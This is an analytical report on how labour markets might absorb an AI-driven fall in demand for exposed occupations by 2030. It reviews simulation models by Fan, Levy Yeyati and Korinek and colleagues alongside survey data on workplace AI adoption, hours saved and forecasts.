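College graduates' pay is a more serious problem for explanations based on technology. It rose fast relative to other workers' pay in the 1980s and 1990s, more slowly after 2000, and not at all after 2010, although computers kept spreading. Research that Bivens and Zipperer cite attributes most of the earlier rise to slower growth in the number of graduates rather than faster growth in demand for them. This counts against the older theory that technology steadily favours the educated. It is weaker evidence against Acemoglu and Restrepo,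 who compare 500 groups of workers and find that wage losses depend on routine work in particular industries. Bivens and Zipperer do not cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper.

Between 2021 and 2023, unemployment was low and the pay gap between college and high-school graduates narrowed, as young workers without degrees moved to better-paid jobs. In the late 1990s, unemployment was also low and most workers saw healthy wage growth while technology changed rapidly. Both episodes are good evidence that the state of the labour market can change relative pay within a few years, regardless of how technology is changing.

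Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. The employment rate of Americans with a high-school education but no degree has fallen sharply since 2000, but Bivens and Zipperer find no comparable fall in other rich countries with access to the same technologies. The German robot study is consistent with this, since existing workers there gained.

### What each side's evidence can separate

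Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the link between lost tasks and lower wages was unaffected when they controlled for declining unions and growing market power. Weaker unions alone are therefore unlikely to have produced their result.

The patent evidence is even harder to explain by policy. Kogan and colleagues control for everything that affected a whole industry or a whole occupation in a given year. To produce their results, a lower minimum wage or a hostile labour law would have to hurt workers in one occupation in one industry just when relevant patents appeared there, but spare people in the same occupation in other industries, which would be a strange coincidence.

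Neither test can measure a general loss of bargaining power. If every American worker's pay had fallen 10 per cent behind productivity because unions weakened everywhere, all 500 groups would have lost equally, so comparisons between them would not show the loss. The EPI's central complaint, that pay for most workers has lagged behind productivity, is largely about a loss of this kind, so evidence on wage gaps between occupations cannot refute it.

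Automation and weaker unions could each explain the wage losses of workers exposed to both, such as men in unionised factories. The two causes are hard to separate because each can lead to the other. A firm may buy robots because a union has raised wages, and the threat of robots may weaken the union. Controlling for union membership therefore removes some of automation's effect from the estimate, or leaves some of the effect of weaker unions in it.

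There is strong evidence that new technology lowered the earnings of workers whose tasks it took over, and that automation explains a large part of the wage gaps that opened between groups after 1980. The evidence on why typical pay grew so slowly is much weaker. Institutions also affect how much displaced workers lose. If most of the harm comes from losing a job, as in the Social Security records, unemployment benefits and plentiful vacancies would reduce it even if automation continued at the same pace.

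### What the exercises leave out

Fan's model leaves out the general gain in output from automation, so removing automation from the model does not remove that gain. The gain would have had to raise pay everywhere by about 36 per cent for textile machine operators who stayed in their jobs to break even. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate the average gain at 4.4 per cent, so those operators were almost certainly worse off, but workers in lightly exposed occupations may have gained overall.

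Fan also leaves out new occupations, using a fixed list of 306 even though technology creates new kinds of work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that had appeared since 1940. Automation did not create all of these jobs, but there would be no robot technicians or programmers without robots or software. Comparing the same occupations with and without automation misses what people in such jobs would have earned in other work.

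Of the factors that counterfactual wage estimates leave out, schooling has the effect that is easiest to predict. Automation cut pay for routine work that did not require a degree, which gave young people a reason to stay in education. Without automation, fewer would have gone to college, and more would have competed for factory and clerical jobs. Estimates that remove automation but keep people's actual education therefore assume too few workers without degrees, and overstate how much higher those workers' pay would have been.

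Without automation, firms would have looked for other ways to cut costs. A textile company that could not buy better machines might have moved production abroad sooner, and some of its operators would have lost their jobs to imports instead. Neither Fan nor Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for this, so their estimates measure what automation did in the economy that existed and probably overstate what workers would have kept without it.

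## How much would be absorbed if AI matched past automation by 2030?

American workers had about 35 years to change occupation in response to automation, and their moves offset roughly two-thirds of the relative fall in demand. Fan's second counterfactual applies a shock of the same size to the occupations exposed to AI, but over about five years.

### The experiment

A simple rule sets the size of the shock:

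AI shock ÷ exposure to AI = automation shock ÷ exposure to automation

If AI could do 40 per cent of an occupation's tasks, demand for that occupation therefore falls by as much as automation reduced demand after 1985 for an occupation 40 per cent exposed to it. The charts start in 2025, the shock reaches full size by 2030, and the simulation follows pay and employment until 2050. Fan does not say how the shock builds up between 2025 and 2030, and reports the results as rounded fractions instead of yearly figures.

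The shock surprises workers when it begins. After that, they foresee the whole path of wages, but they respond to pay as weakly as Americans did between 1976 and 2019.

### The results

The labour market absorbs less than one-third of the shock by the time the shock is complete, and another third over later decades. The last two rows of the table apply these shares to a shock worth 30 per cent of wages, with σ = 1.34.

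| | Automation since 1985 | AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the shock reaches full size | About 35 years | About 5 years |
| Share absorbed by then | About two-thirds | Less than one-third |
| Share absorbed after further decades | About two-thirds | Nearly two-thirds |
| Relative pay in exposed occupations | Slow, steady fall | Sharp fall, then slow recovery |
| Share of relative wage losses that workers recover by moving | About half | About one-third |
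| Fall in relative pay on completion, for a 30% shock | 10% | More than 20% |
| Fall in relative employment on completion, for a 30% shock | 27% | Less than 13% |

The recovery after 2030 happens because people keep leaving the exposed occupations, which makes the remaining workers scarcer. It takes decades, so it would mostly benefit younger people. A data analyst aged 45 in 2030 would be 65 in 2050, when the simulation ends.

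In the long-run model, workers recover more of a large loss from AI than of an equal loss from automation. Speed also reverses this result: when the model is run over time, workers recover one-third of the loss from AI and half of the loss from automation. This is probably because a slow shock gives people decades to find a suitable job elsewhere while their pay is still close to its old level.

Foresight does not help workers much. Those who know that pay in data analysis will fall can leave early, but they also know that it will fall in financial analysis and market research.

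### How large is the shock?

In the automation run, relative pay fell by about 50 log points in an occupation that machines could take over completely. If that fall was one-third of the shock, the shock was about 150 log points. Under Fan's rule, AI would cause the same shock in a fully exposed occupation by 2030. With less than one-third of it absorbed by then, relative pay in that occupation would be down by more than 100 log points, or more than 63 per cent.

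The charts show a smaller effect. Their scales limit the shock to less than 100 log points and the fall in relative pay to less than 70 log points, or about 50 per cent. Fan also describes AI's total impact as equal to automation's, which is consistent with the rule only if occupations are, on average, equally exposed to both technologies. That may explain the difference, but the paper does not reconcile the two. The share absorbed is more reliable than the size of the wage fall, because in the model the share depends mainly on the speed of the shock and the pattern of exposure.

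On either reading, the scenario is extreme. Economists, for example, are 86 per cent exposed to AI. They would lose about 82 per cent of their tasks by 2030 under a shock of 150 log points per unit of exposure, or about 60 per cent under a shock of 80 log points. Within about five years, firms would have to hand AI most of the tasks that ChatGPT rated as feasible for it to do. Fan attaches no probability to this. The run shows how the labour market would cope if it happened, and cannot serve as a forecast.

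### Why the demand elasticity matters

When σ is lower, the labour market absorbs a larger share of the shock, but workers lose more pay. As in the clerks' example, the shock equals the loss of tasks divided by σ, and the fall in relative wages equals the loss of tasks divided by σ + θ.

Suppose AI cuts an occupation's share of tasks by 40 log points, or 33 per cent. The long-run supply elasticity is 2.45, as in the toy model. Few workers will have had time to move by 2030, so the example uses a lower elasticity of 0.6 for that year. This value was chosen because, with σ = 1.34, it gives absorption of 31 per cent, in line with the simulation. All falls in the table are in log points.

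| σ | Size of shock | Pass-through by 2030 | Relative wage fall by 2030 | Long-run pass-through | Long-run relative wage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 63% | 25 | 29% | 12 |
| 1.34 | 30 | 69% | 21 | 35% | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 77% | 15 | 45% | 9 |

Anyone who compares two studies by their pass-through alone could therefore conclude that workers fare better in the one where they lose more.

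The choice of σ matters more in the short run. The fall in wages differs between the top and bottom rows by 10 points in 2030 but by only 3 in the long run. When workers cannot yet move, their pay depends mostly on how flexible employers are.

The effect of σ is weaker in Fan's own exercise because Fan infers the loss of tasks from the fall in pay that automation caused, rather than taking it as given. A lower σ implies that automation took fewer tasks, so the AI shock is smaller too. If automation lowered relative pay by 10 log points in the long run, an equivalent AI shock would lower it by about 22 log points by 2030 with σ = 1, 20 with σ = 1.34 and 17 with σ = 2.

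### Would AI affect demand as automation did?

The rule behind the shock assumes that AI reduces demand for labour as much per exposed task as older machines did. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo review task models that distinguish technologies that take over tasks from those that make workers better at the tasks they keep. Using patent evidence, Kogan and colleagues find that the two types affect pay differently.

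If firms use AI partly as a tool for analysts, the shock is smaller than Fan assumes and relative wages fall less. The share absorbed might not change much, unless AI replaces workers in one occupation and assists workers in a similar one. Displaced workers could then move to the second occupation, and the share absorbed would rise.

The assumption could also be too mild. Automation since 1985 required firms to buy and install machinery, and they may not have automated every task they could. Software that runs on existing computers is easier to install, so firms might automate a larger share of the tasks it can do.

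### What if AI can do more than the ratings allow?

Fan holds exposure fixed at the share of tasks ChatGPT judged feasible for AI, about a third. AI agents, which carry out long sequences of work on a computer, can now do more than ChatGPT rated feasible. This makes the potential shock larger and can also make moving less useful.

In the four-occupation example, suppose that AI reduces demand by 40 per cent for data analysts and by 20 per cent for market researchers, and does not affect welders or assemblers. In the long run, data analysts' pay falls by 19 per cent relative to welders' pay. If AI then improves at market research and the drop in demand there also reaches 40 per cent, the analysts' relative loss grows to 22 per cent. AI has taken no further tasks from the analysts, but they lose more because market research, their best alternative, now pays less.

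Improvements that spread to manual work, for example through better robots, would have the opposite effect on relative pay. Demand for welders would fall too, narrowing the pay gap between them and data analysts. Neither group would be better off, and relative wages would not reflect most of the damage.

### New occupations and easier entry

The run follows a fixed list of occupations. New kinds of work would give displaced people more places to go, so leaving them out understates absorption. The error is probably small by 2030 and larger by 2050, since new occupations take time to grow. New occupations may also offset less displacement than they once did. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), research on past innovations shows that in recent decades the demand created by labour-augmenting technologies has not kept pace with the demand removed by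 automation.

AI could also change who can do existing work. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) argues that AI can lower the expertise an occupation requires, letting more people do it. In their model, wages in an occupation depend on whether the gain in productivity outweighs the effect of workers becoming less scarce. Fan's model excludes such changes in entry requirements because its skill distances are fixed. Lower requirements could make absorption harder if they bring more competitors into shrinking occupations, or easier if they let displaced workers move into growing ones.

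### Fifteen groups and a new draw every year

The simulation uses the same 15 groups of occupations as the short-run elasticity estimate, so it leaves out moves within a group, which are the easiest. This makes the labour market look less flexible than it is, particularly where exposure varies among similar jobs.

As in the automation run, drawing new suitabilities every year inflates the gains from moving, so the estimate that one-third of losses are recovered is probably too high for experienced workers. The draws have little effect on the share of the shock absorbed, because Fan estimates the response to pay from actual moves, which already reflect how attached people are to their occupations.

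### Workers without savings

Workers in Fan's model spend everything they earn each year. In reality, people with savings could use them to soften the drop in pay around 2030, so the model overstates how much the transition hurts them. The effect of savings on absorption is less clear, because they could pay for retraining but could also let a data analyst stay in the occupation and wait for relative pay to recover. Many American households have little saved, so assuming they have no savings is unlikely to cause a large error for the typical worker.

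### Ordinary years and job loss

The short-run elasticity of 0.07 comes from data on decades in which no technology displaced people as quickly as the scenario assumes. It measures how a few people respond to a pay gap when most others stay where they are. If millions looked for new work at once, they would compete for the same training places and vacancies.

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this congestion. In the model, machines eventually take over 35 per cent of all labour tasks, and firms have automated a tenth of that share at the start. Displaced workers must retrain before they find a new job, and the retraining system can handle only a limited number each year. Unlike the people in Fan's model, they can also leave the labour force, for example by retiring or claiming disability benefits.

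Levy Yeyati compares slow and fast AI adoption with the same end point. Adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in the slow case and 4.4 years in the fast case, which is close to the timetable in Fan's scenario. Retraining capacity is 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, equal to the peak flow of displaced workers in the slow case. In the fast case, the peak flow is 8.75 per cent, more than three times that capacity.

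The queue then grows, and each person in it waits longer. Those who finish retraining arrive in the growing sector at about the same time, which holds down wages there. Both effects make persisting less worthwhile, and the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently rises from 8 to 26 per cent. Since the transition displaces 31.5 per cent of the workforce in total, this is an increase from 2.5 to 8.2 per cent of all workers.

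The 8 per cent comes from a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers, and Levy Yeyati chose the model's parameters to match it, so it is not a finding. Retraining capacity is also an assumption, and halving it raises the share who leave to 24 per cent in the slow case and 45 per cent in the fast one. These large increases support the idea that an elasticity measured in calm years overstates how well workers would adjust in a crowded labour market.

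Through congestion, displaced workers also make things worse for one another. At the peak of the slow transition, an additional displaced worker loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings and, by lengthening the queue, costs other people another 1.29 years. Firms have no reason to count that second loss in deciding when to automate, which is a further argument for slowing adoption, separate from those based on inequality and borrowing limits.

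A large, visible shock could also make absorption easier by leading governments and employers to expand training and persuading people to consider work they would normally reject. But Levy Yeyati finds that if capacity grows by 5 per cent a year, the productivity gain needed to justify the faster transition falls only from 7.2 to 6.5 per cent, so a modest expansion would not solve the problem.

When people in exposed occupations stop working altogether, workers there become scarcer, which supports the pay of those who remain, just as a move to care work would. A measure of absorption based only on relative wages and employment would therefore rise, even though the people who left had lost their whole wage. Fan leaves out job loss and so overstates the fall in relative wages and understates the loss of income.

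### What happens to average wages?

Fan also leaves out the growth in output that AI would bring. That growth does not change the share absorbed, but it determines whether people end up poorer. A worker whose pay falls by 20 per cent relative to unexposed occupations avoids a pay cut only if pay in those occupations rises by at least 25 per cent.

Levy Yeyati uses three estimates of how much AI will raise labour productivity: 1.4 per cent, based on the working hours that people report saving, and 4.1 and 9.4 per cent, based on OECD projections over ten years. If gains of this size came with Fan's shock, workers in highly exposed occupations would almost certainly earn less in real terms in 2030 than before the shock, even if the average wage had risen. A technology that took over most of an economist's tasks would probably raise productivity by more than these estimates, but it would have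 to do so very quickly to keep real wages from falling in the exposed occupations.

Speeding up the transition brings the productivity gain forward, but also puts more people out of work for longer. Levy Yeyati calculates that productivity must eventually rise by at least 12 per cent for the faster path to raise total output, which is more than any of the three estimates. Counting the value of free time to people who stop working lowers the threshold to 7.2 per cent, which only the highest estimate exceeds. The OECD projections date from 2024 and may be too low for today's AI, but more capable AI also raises the threshold because it displaces more people. If machines eventually took over 45 per cent of tasks instead of 35 per cent, the threshold would rise from 7.2 to 9.9 per cent.

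## How fast is AI being adopted at work?

Fan's second counterfactual assumes that firms adopt AI on the scale of past automation by 2030. Even on the milder reading of Fan's charts, an occupation with average exposure would lose about 30 per cent of its tasks relative to an unexposed one. To judge whether firms could adopt AI that fast, it helps to separate four quantities that people often confuse.

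Suppose a bank employs 100 clerks. AI could do half of their work, 45 of them use it, it helps with 6 per cent of their hours, and it saves the bank the work of two clerks. All four numbers describe how far AI has spread, and the last three are close to American averages for mid-2026. Only the last, the labour saved, resembles the shock in Fan's model.

### What AI models can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. Task length is how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

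The rate at which AI time horizons are growing is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis, allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

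AI models do worse on tasks when a computer can't check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success and so works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can tell whether the model succeeded.

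### How many workers and firms use AI

The share of American workers who say they use generative AI for their job rose from 33 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The figures come from their quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults, weighted to match official statistics. In August 2026 the share fell to 40.5 per cent, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. With roughly 3,500 workers in each wave, chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop, but a change in who joined the online panel might. The series also dipped in late 2024 before climbing again, so one quarter is not enough to call a reversal.

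Other surveys put the share of workers who use AI in their jobs between 45 and 52 per cent. Gallup found that 52 per cent used it in the second quarter of 2026, and that 15 per cent used it daily (Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026). Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 workers that summer for *AI and Time at Work* (2026) and found that 45 per cent used AI for work at least once a month. Another 10 per cent had tried it once or twice, and counting them would raise the figure to 55 per cent.

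Firms report much less use than workers do. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. In September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and 3.7 per cent said yes (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). By late 2025 about 10 per cent did. In November 2025 the Bureau started asking about AI in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18 per cent. The change of wording raised the measured rate by more than two years of growth had. With the new wording, the rate rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses the Bureau's data.

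| Who answers | What counts as use | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Workers (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | Generative AI for the job | 40.5% (August 2026) |
| Workers (Lazer and colleagues) | AI for work at least monthly | 45% (summer 2026) |
| Workers (Gallup) | AI in the job | 52% (second quarter 2026) |
| Firms (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% (early October 2026) |

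Most of the gap between the adoption rates for firms and workers arises because the firm rate counts every firm equally, whatever its size. By October 2026, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that adopting firms made up 18 per cent of all firms but accounted for 32 per cent of employment in the Bureau's data for November 2025 to January 2026.

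Firm size explains only part of the gap between surveys of firms and workers. About 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). The surveys cover slightly different populations, but some of these workers were probably at firms that told the Bureau they did not use AI. Their managers may not have known they were using a chatbot, or may have thought the use too trivial to report. Senior executives err in the other direction. The Atlanta Fed's survey of them implies that 78 per cent of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. According to the trade news site TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's explanations for such gaps include the wording of the questions, how much use respondents think worth mentioning, and their wish to look up to date.

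### How much work AI touches

Most of these surveys count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user. Adoption is far lower when measured by time. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, generative AI assisted with 4.1 per cent of American work hours in late 2024 and 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The figure in the August wave was 5.3 per cent.

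Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, also measured use task by task. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers use it. But among workers who do a given task, the share who use AI for it exceeds half in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks and never exceeds 70 per cent. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

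Fan's scenario makes each occupation's shock proportional to its exposure, but exposure only partly predicts use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues compared actual use with several exposure scores and found that the scores explain between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation across occupations. The scores predict that 61 per cent of medical secretaries use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary of the research. Privacy rules and the cost of errors probably hold them back. Among special education teachers, 71 per cent use it, about twice the predicted share, perhaps because they plan their own work. Actual use is still concentrated in computing, business and professional occupations, which require similar skills, so the clustering in Fan's model is not just a product of the exposure scores.

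AI companies publish another kind of usage data by sorting customers' conversations into O*NET tasks. The results for Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot correlate weakly with one another and with the survey, never above 0.4. The sorting software usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it puts a lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper under the same task, editing documents. That task accounts for more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, although only 2.4 per cent of workers have an occupation for which O*NET lists it. Conversation data also leave out everybody who doesn't use the product, so they can't give an adoption rate. They are better evidence of what users ask for than of which occupations AI is changing.

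### How much labour AI replaces

No survey measures this directly, and the nearest substitute is time saved. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used generative AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the time saved was equal to 1.4 per cent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The tracker gives 2.1 per cent for August.

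That figure is probably too low because the survey's top answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saves five hours gives the same answer as someone who saves fifteen. Lazer and colleagues find that 9 per cent of workers say they save at least eight hours a week, and that these workers account for slightly more than half of the hours saved. If so, total savings are at least 3 per cent of a 40-hour week. Both figures rely on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

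Saving workers' time does not necessarily reduce the number of workers an employer needs, because a clerk who finishes early may do more work, do it better or go home. Firms have so far reported little change in employment. In the winter of 2025–26, the US Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, and 2.3 per cent reported an increase, 2.0 per cent a decrease and the rest no change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

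Surveys of workers would miss AI systems that replace workers without any worker using them. If a hotel replaces a receptionist with an AI system that answers the telephone, no receptionist uses the system, and the survey no longer includes the one who was replaced. Only 7.6 per cent of receptionists and information clerks say they use AI, which could mean that AI has barely affected the occupation or that it does some of the work without receptionists using it.

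Even so, the current trend falls far short of Fan's scenario. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of hours saved grew fast enough to double every 29 months. At that pace, it would reach about 8 per cent by the end of 2030. Reaching 30 per cent by then, roughly what the scenario requires of an average occupation, would mean doubling every 14 months, or every 17 months if the current share is 3 per cent, the higher estimate. The comparison is crude because hours saved are not tasks lost, but better measurement of today's users would not close a gap this wide.

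### Personal computers, the internet and robots

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) compares generative AI with earlier technologies, measuring each from the release of its first mass-market product. By late 2024, generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer had. When use at home is included, it had spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet. Generative AI has since reached about 44 per cent of workers, in a third of the time that personal computers took, according to Harvard's tracker.

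The comparison somewhat favours AI. To get staff using personal computers in the 1980s, a firm had to buy one for each desk, while a chatbot runs on computers and an internet connection that firms already have. The measure also counts any use, however brief, and someone with a computer on their desk probably used it for more of the day than a typical worker now uses AI.

Industrial robots can't be measured on the same scale, because the worker a robot replaces never becomes a user. Statisticians count robots installed instead. Fan's scenario compresses 35 years of automation into five, so AI would have to replace labour about seven times as fast as automation did. Chatbot use has spread about three times as fast as personal computer use did, but getting people to use software is easier than replacing labour with it.

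### Forecasts for 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the public what they expected. They described three possible states of AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
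- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of paralegals, customer service agents and clerical staff.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, so a respondent could expect rapid progress but slow adoption. An AI system qualifies only if it does the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 per cent chance and the rapid one 14 per cent, which leaves about 39 per cent for the slow one.

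Yet the economists expected the economy to change little, with output growing at about 2.5 per cent a year, and gave delays in adoption as one reason. Even in the rapid scenario, they forecast growth of only 3.3 per cent in 2030, with 59 per cent of adults in the labour force, down from 62.6 per cent in 2025, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports. They disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

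The software part of the slow scenario already looks out of date. A horizon of 27 hours is more than three working days, and at the current pace METR's measure would pass five working days early in 2027. However, METR's horizon is the task length at which models succeed half the time, while the moderate scenario requires success at almost all such jobs. METR's tasks are also more neatly defined than most freelance work.

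Forecasts of AI capability made in 2025 have mostly proved too cautious, even some that seemed extreme. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, now thinks actual progress is ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to and that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. They calculate that AI's contribution to the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

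Firms' forecasts of their own AI adoption have been much more accurate than forecasts of AI capability. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 per cent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use matched this by the end of June. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 per cent did, according to TechInformed's report on research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Capability has advanced faster than predicted while adoption has matched firms' plans, so the two evidently don't progress at the same pace.

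### What sets the pace?

The speed at which organisations can change may limit how quickly they adopt AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions can change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, lists further causes of delay, including regulation, the cost of reorganising a firm around a new technology, and opposition from workers and the public.

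The adoption figures fit well with the idea that habits and training limit how much people use AI at work. Medical secretaries have access to the same models as everyone else but rarely use them. Lazer and colleagues find that 83 per cent of AI users with formal training from their employer save at least an hour a week, compared with 67 per cent of users without it, although employers may train the people who stand to gain most. If habits and training are the constraint, a better model will change little in the short run.

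The opposing argument is that agents make most of this adjustment unnecessary. Each clerk has to learn when to use a chatbot and how to correct it. With an agent that returns finished work, as with an outside contractor, the firm has to decide what to order, but its staff need not change how they work. A new competitor can start with agents and have no staff to retrain. AI companies are the best example so far, since METR's estimate implies that heavy AI use has already sped up research at one of them. They are also an unusually easy case, because their staff know the technology especially well and much of their work is code that a computer can test.

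Much therefore depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report, and an agent can write one instead, but only half of its attempts are acceptable. If checking takes three hours and the analyst must redo every failure, the average report takes 3 + 5 = 8 hours, a saving of 20 per cent. If checking takes five hours, the agent saves nothing. If a computer can do the checking and the analyst spends no time on it, the saving is 50 per cent. Raising the agent's success rate to 90 per cent cuts the average to four hours even with three hours of checking, so improvements in reliability can lead a firm to adopt AI suddenly after years of seeing little benefit in it.

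Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. METR's results on judgement tasks are consistent with this. But their argument depends on people still being needed to specify and check the work, and the history of AI forecasts since 2025 gives little reason to assume that this will be true in 2030.

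The pace of adoption will probably differ between occupations more than Fan's scenario allows. Programmers, whose output a computer can test, could face a shock roughly on its timetable. Occupations that depend on judgement, confidential records or legal responsibility are more likely to follow the slower trend in the surveys, even where they are just as exposed. That would leave displaced programmers some similar occupations to move into for a few years, so the labour market would absorb more of the early shock than if AI reached all exposed occupations at once.

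## Would workers lose jobs or take lower wages?

A displaced programmer who could move into a similar occupation still has to find a job there, which can take months. Fan's model leaves those months out. It assumes that pay in every occupation adjusts until employers want as many people as want to work there, so it cannot show whether people would lose their jobs or take a pay cut.

The opposite assumption, that wages never change, also settles the question in advance because it rules out pay cuts. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) makes this assumption in its simulation of a labour market where AI systems can fill jobs. Unemployment rises by 3.4 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on how easily job-seekers and employers find each other. The simulation cannot show how many of the lost jobs lower pay would have saved.

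### How a fall in demand becomes unemployment

The more slowly pay falls after a shock, the more jobs are lost. In this version of the 100-clerk example, the shock is worth 30 per cent of the clerks' pay, σ = 1.34, and none of them can become carers. If their relative pay drops by the full 30 per cent, employers keep all 100. If it doesn't change, employers want 33 fewer clerks (a fall of 1.34 × 30, or 40 log points). If it drops by 15 per cent, they want 18 fewer.

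Pay usually falls slowly. Studies reviewed in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) find that employers reset basic pay about once a year and rarely cut it in money terms. A real pay cut then has to come from inflation, and a large one can take a decade.

Unemployment also depends on how long people search for work. If employers lay off 1 per cent of the workforce every month, about 3 per cent of the workforce is out of work because of the layoffs when a search takes three months, and about 8 per cent when it takes eight. Searches take longer when vacancies are in occupations that the unemployed have never worked in.

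### A model with both outcomes

Korinek and colleagues combine slow pay cuts and slow job searches in a model of the US economy up to 2030. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company that makes Claude, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how large people expect AI's effects to be. The model also uses records of how customers use Claude to estimate how many tasks AI affects today. However, the paper lists every equation and parameter, and an online tool lets anyone change the main assumptions. Outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

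The model sorts workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62 per cent of workers. All other occupations, such as construction, transport and personal care, employ the rest. AI can do only cognitive tasks, and before it arrives both groups earn the same wage. From then on, the same sequence repeats each month:

1. AI takes over some cognitive tasks and helps workers with others. Both reduce the number of cognitive workers that employers want, while cheaper output raises demand for the work that AI cannot do.
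2. Cognitive pay starts to fall towards the level at which every cognitive worker would have a job. Each year it closes half of the remaining gap.
3. At the current pay, employers still want fewer cognitive workers than they have. They stop replacing people who leave and lay off the rest of the surplus.
4. The other occupations need more people, but they open vacancies for only part of the shortage each month.
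5. Unemployed cognitive workers look for jobs in both groups, with much less success outside their own.

Korinek and colleagues used the Current Population Survey from 2010 to 2019 to measure how much less effective job search is outside a worker's own group. Of the unemployed cognitive workers who found a job, 19 per cent found it in the other group, while 11 per cent of job finders from that group moved into cognitive work. These figures imply that an hour spent searching outside one's own group is only 17 per cent as effective as an hour spent searching within it.

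The three scenarios differ in how far AI advances and in how hard it is for workers to adjust.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
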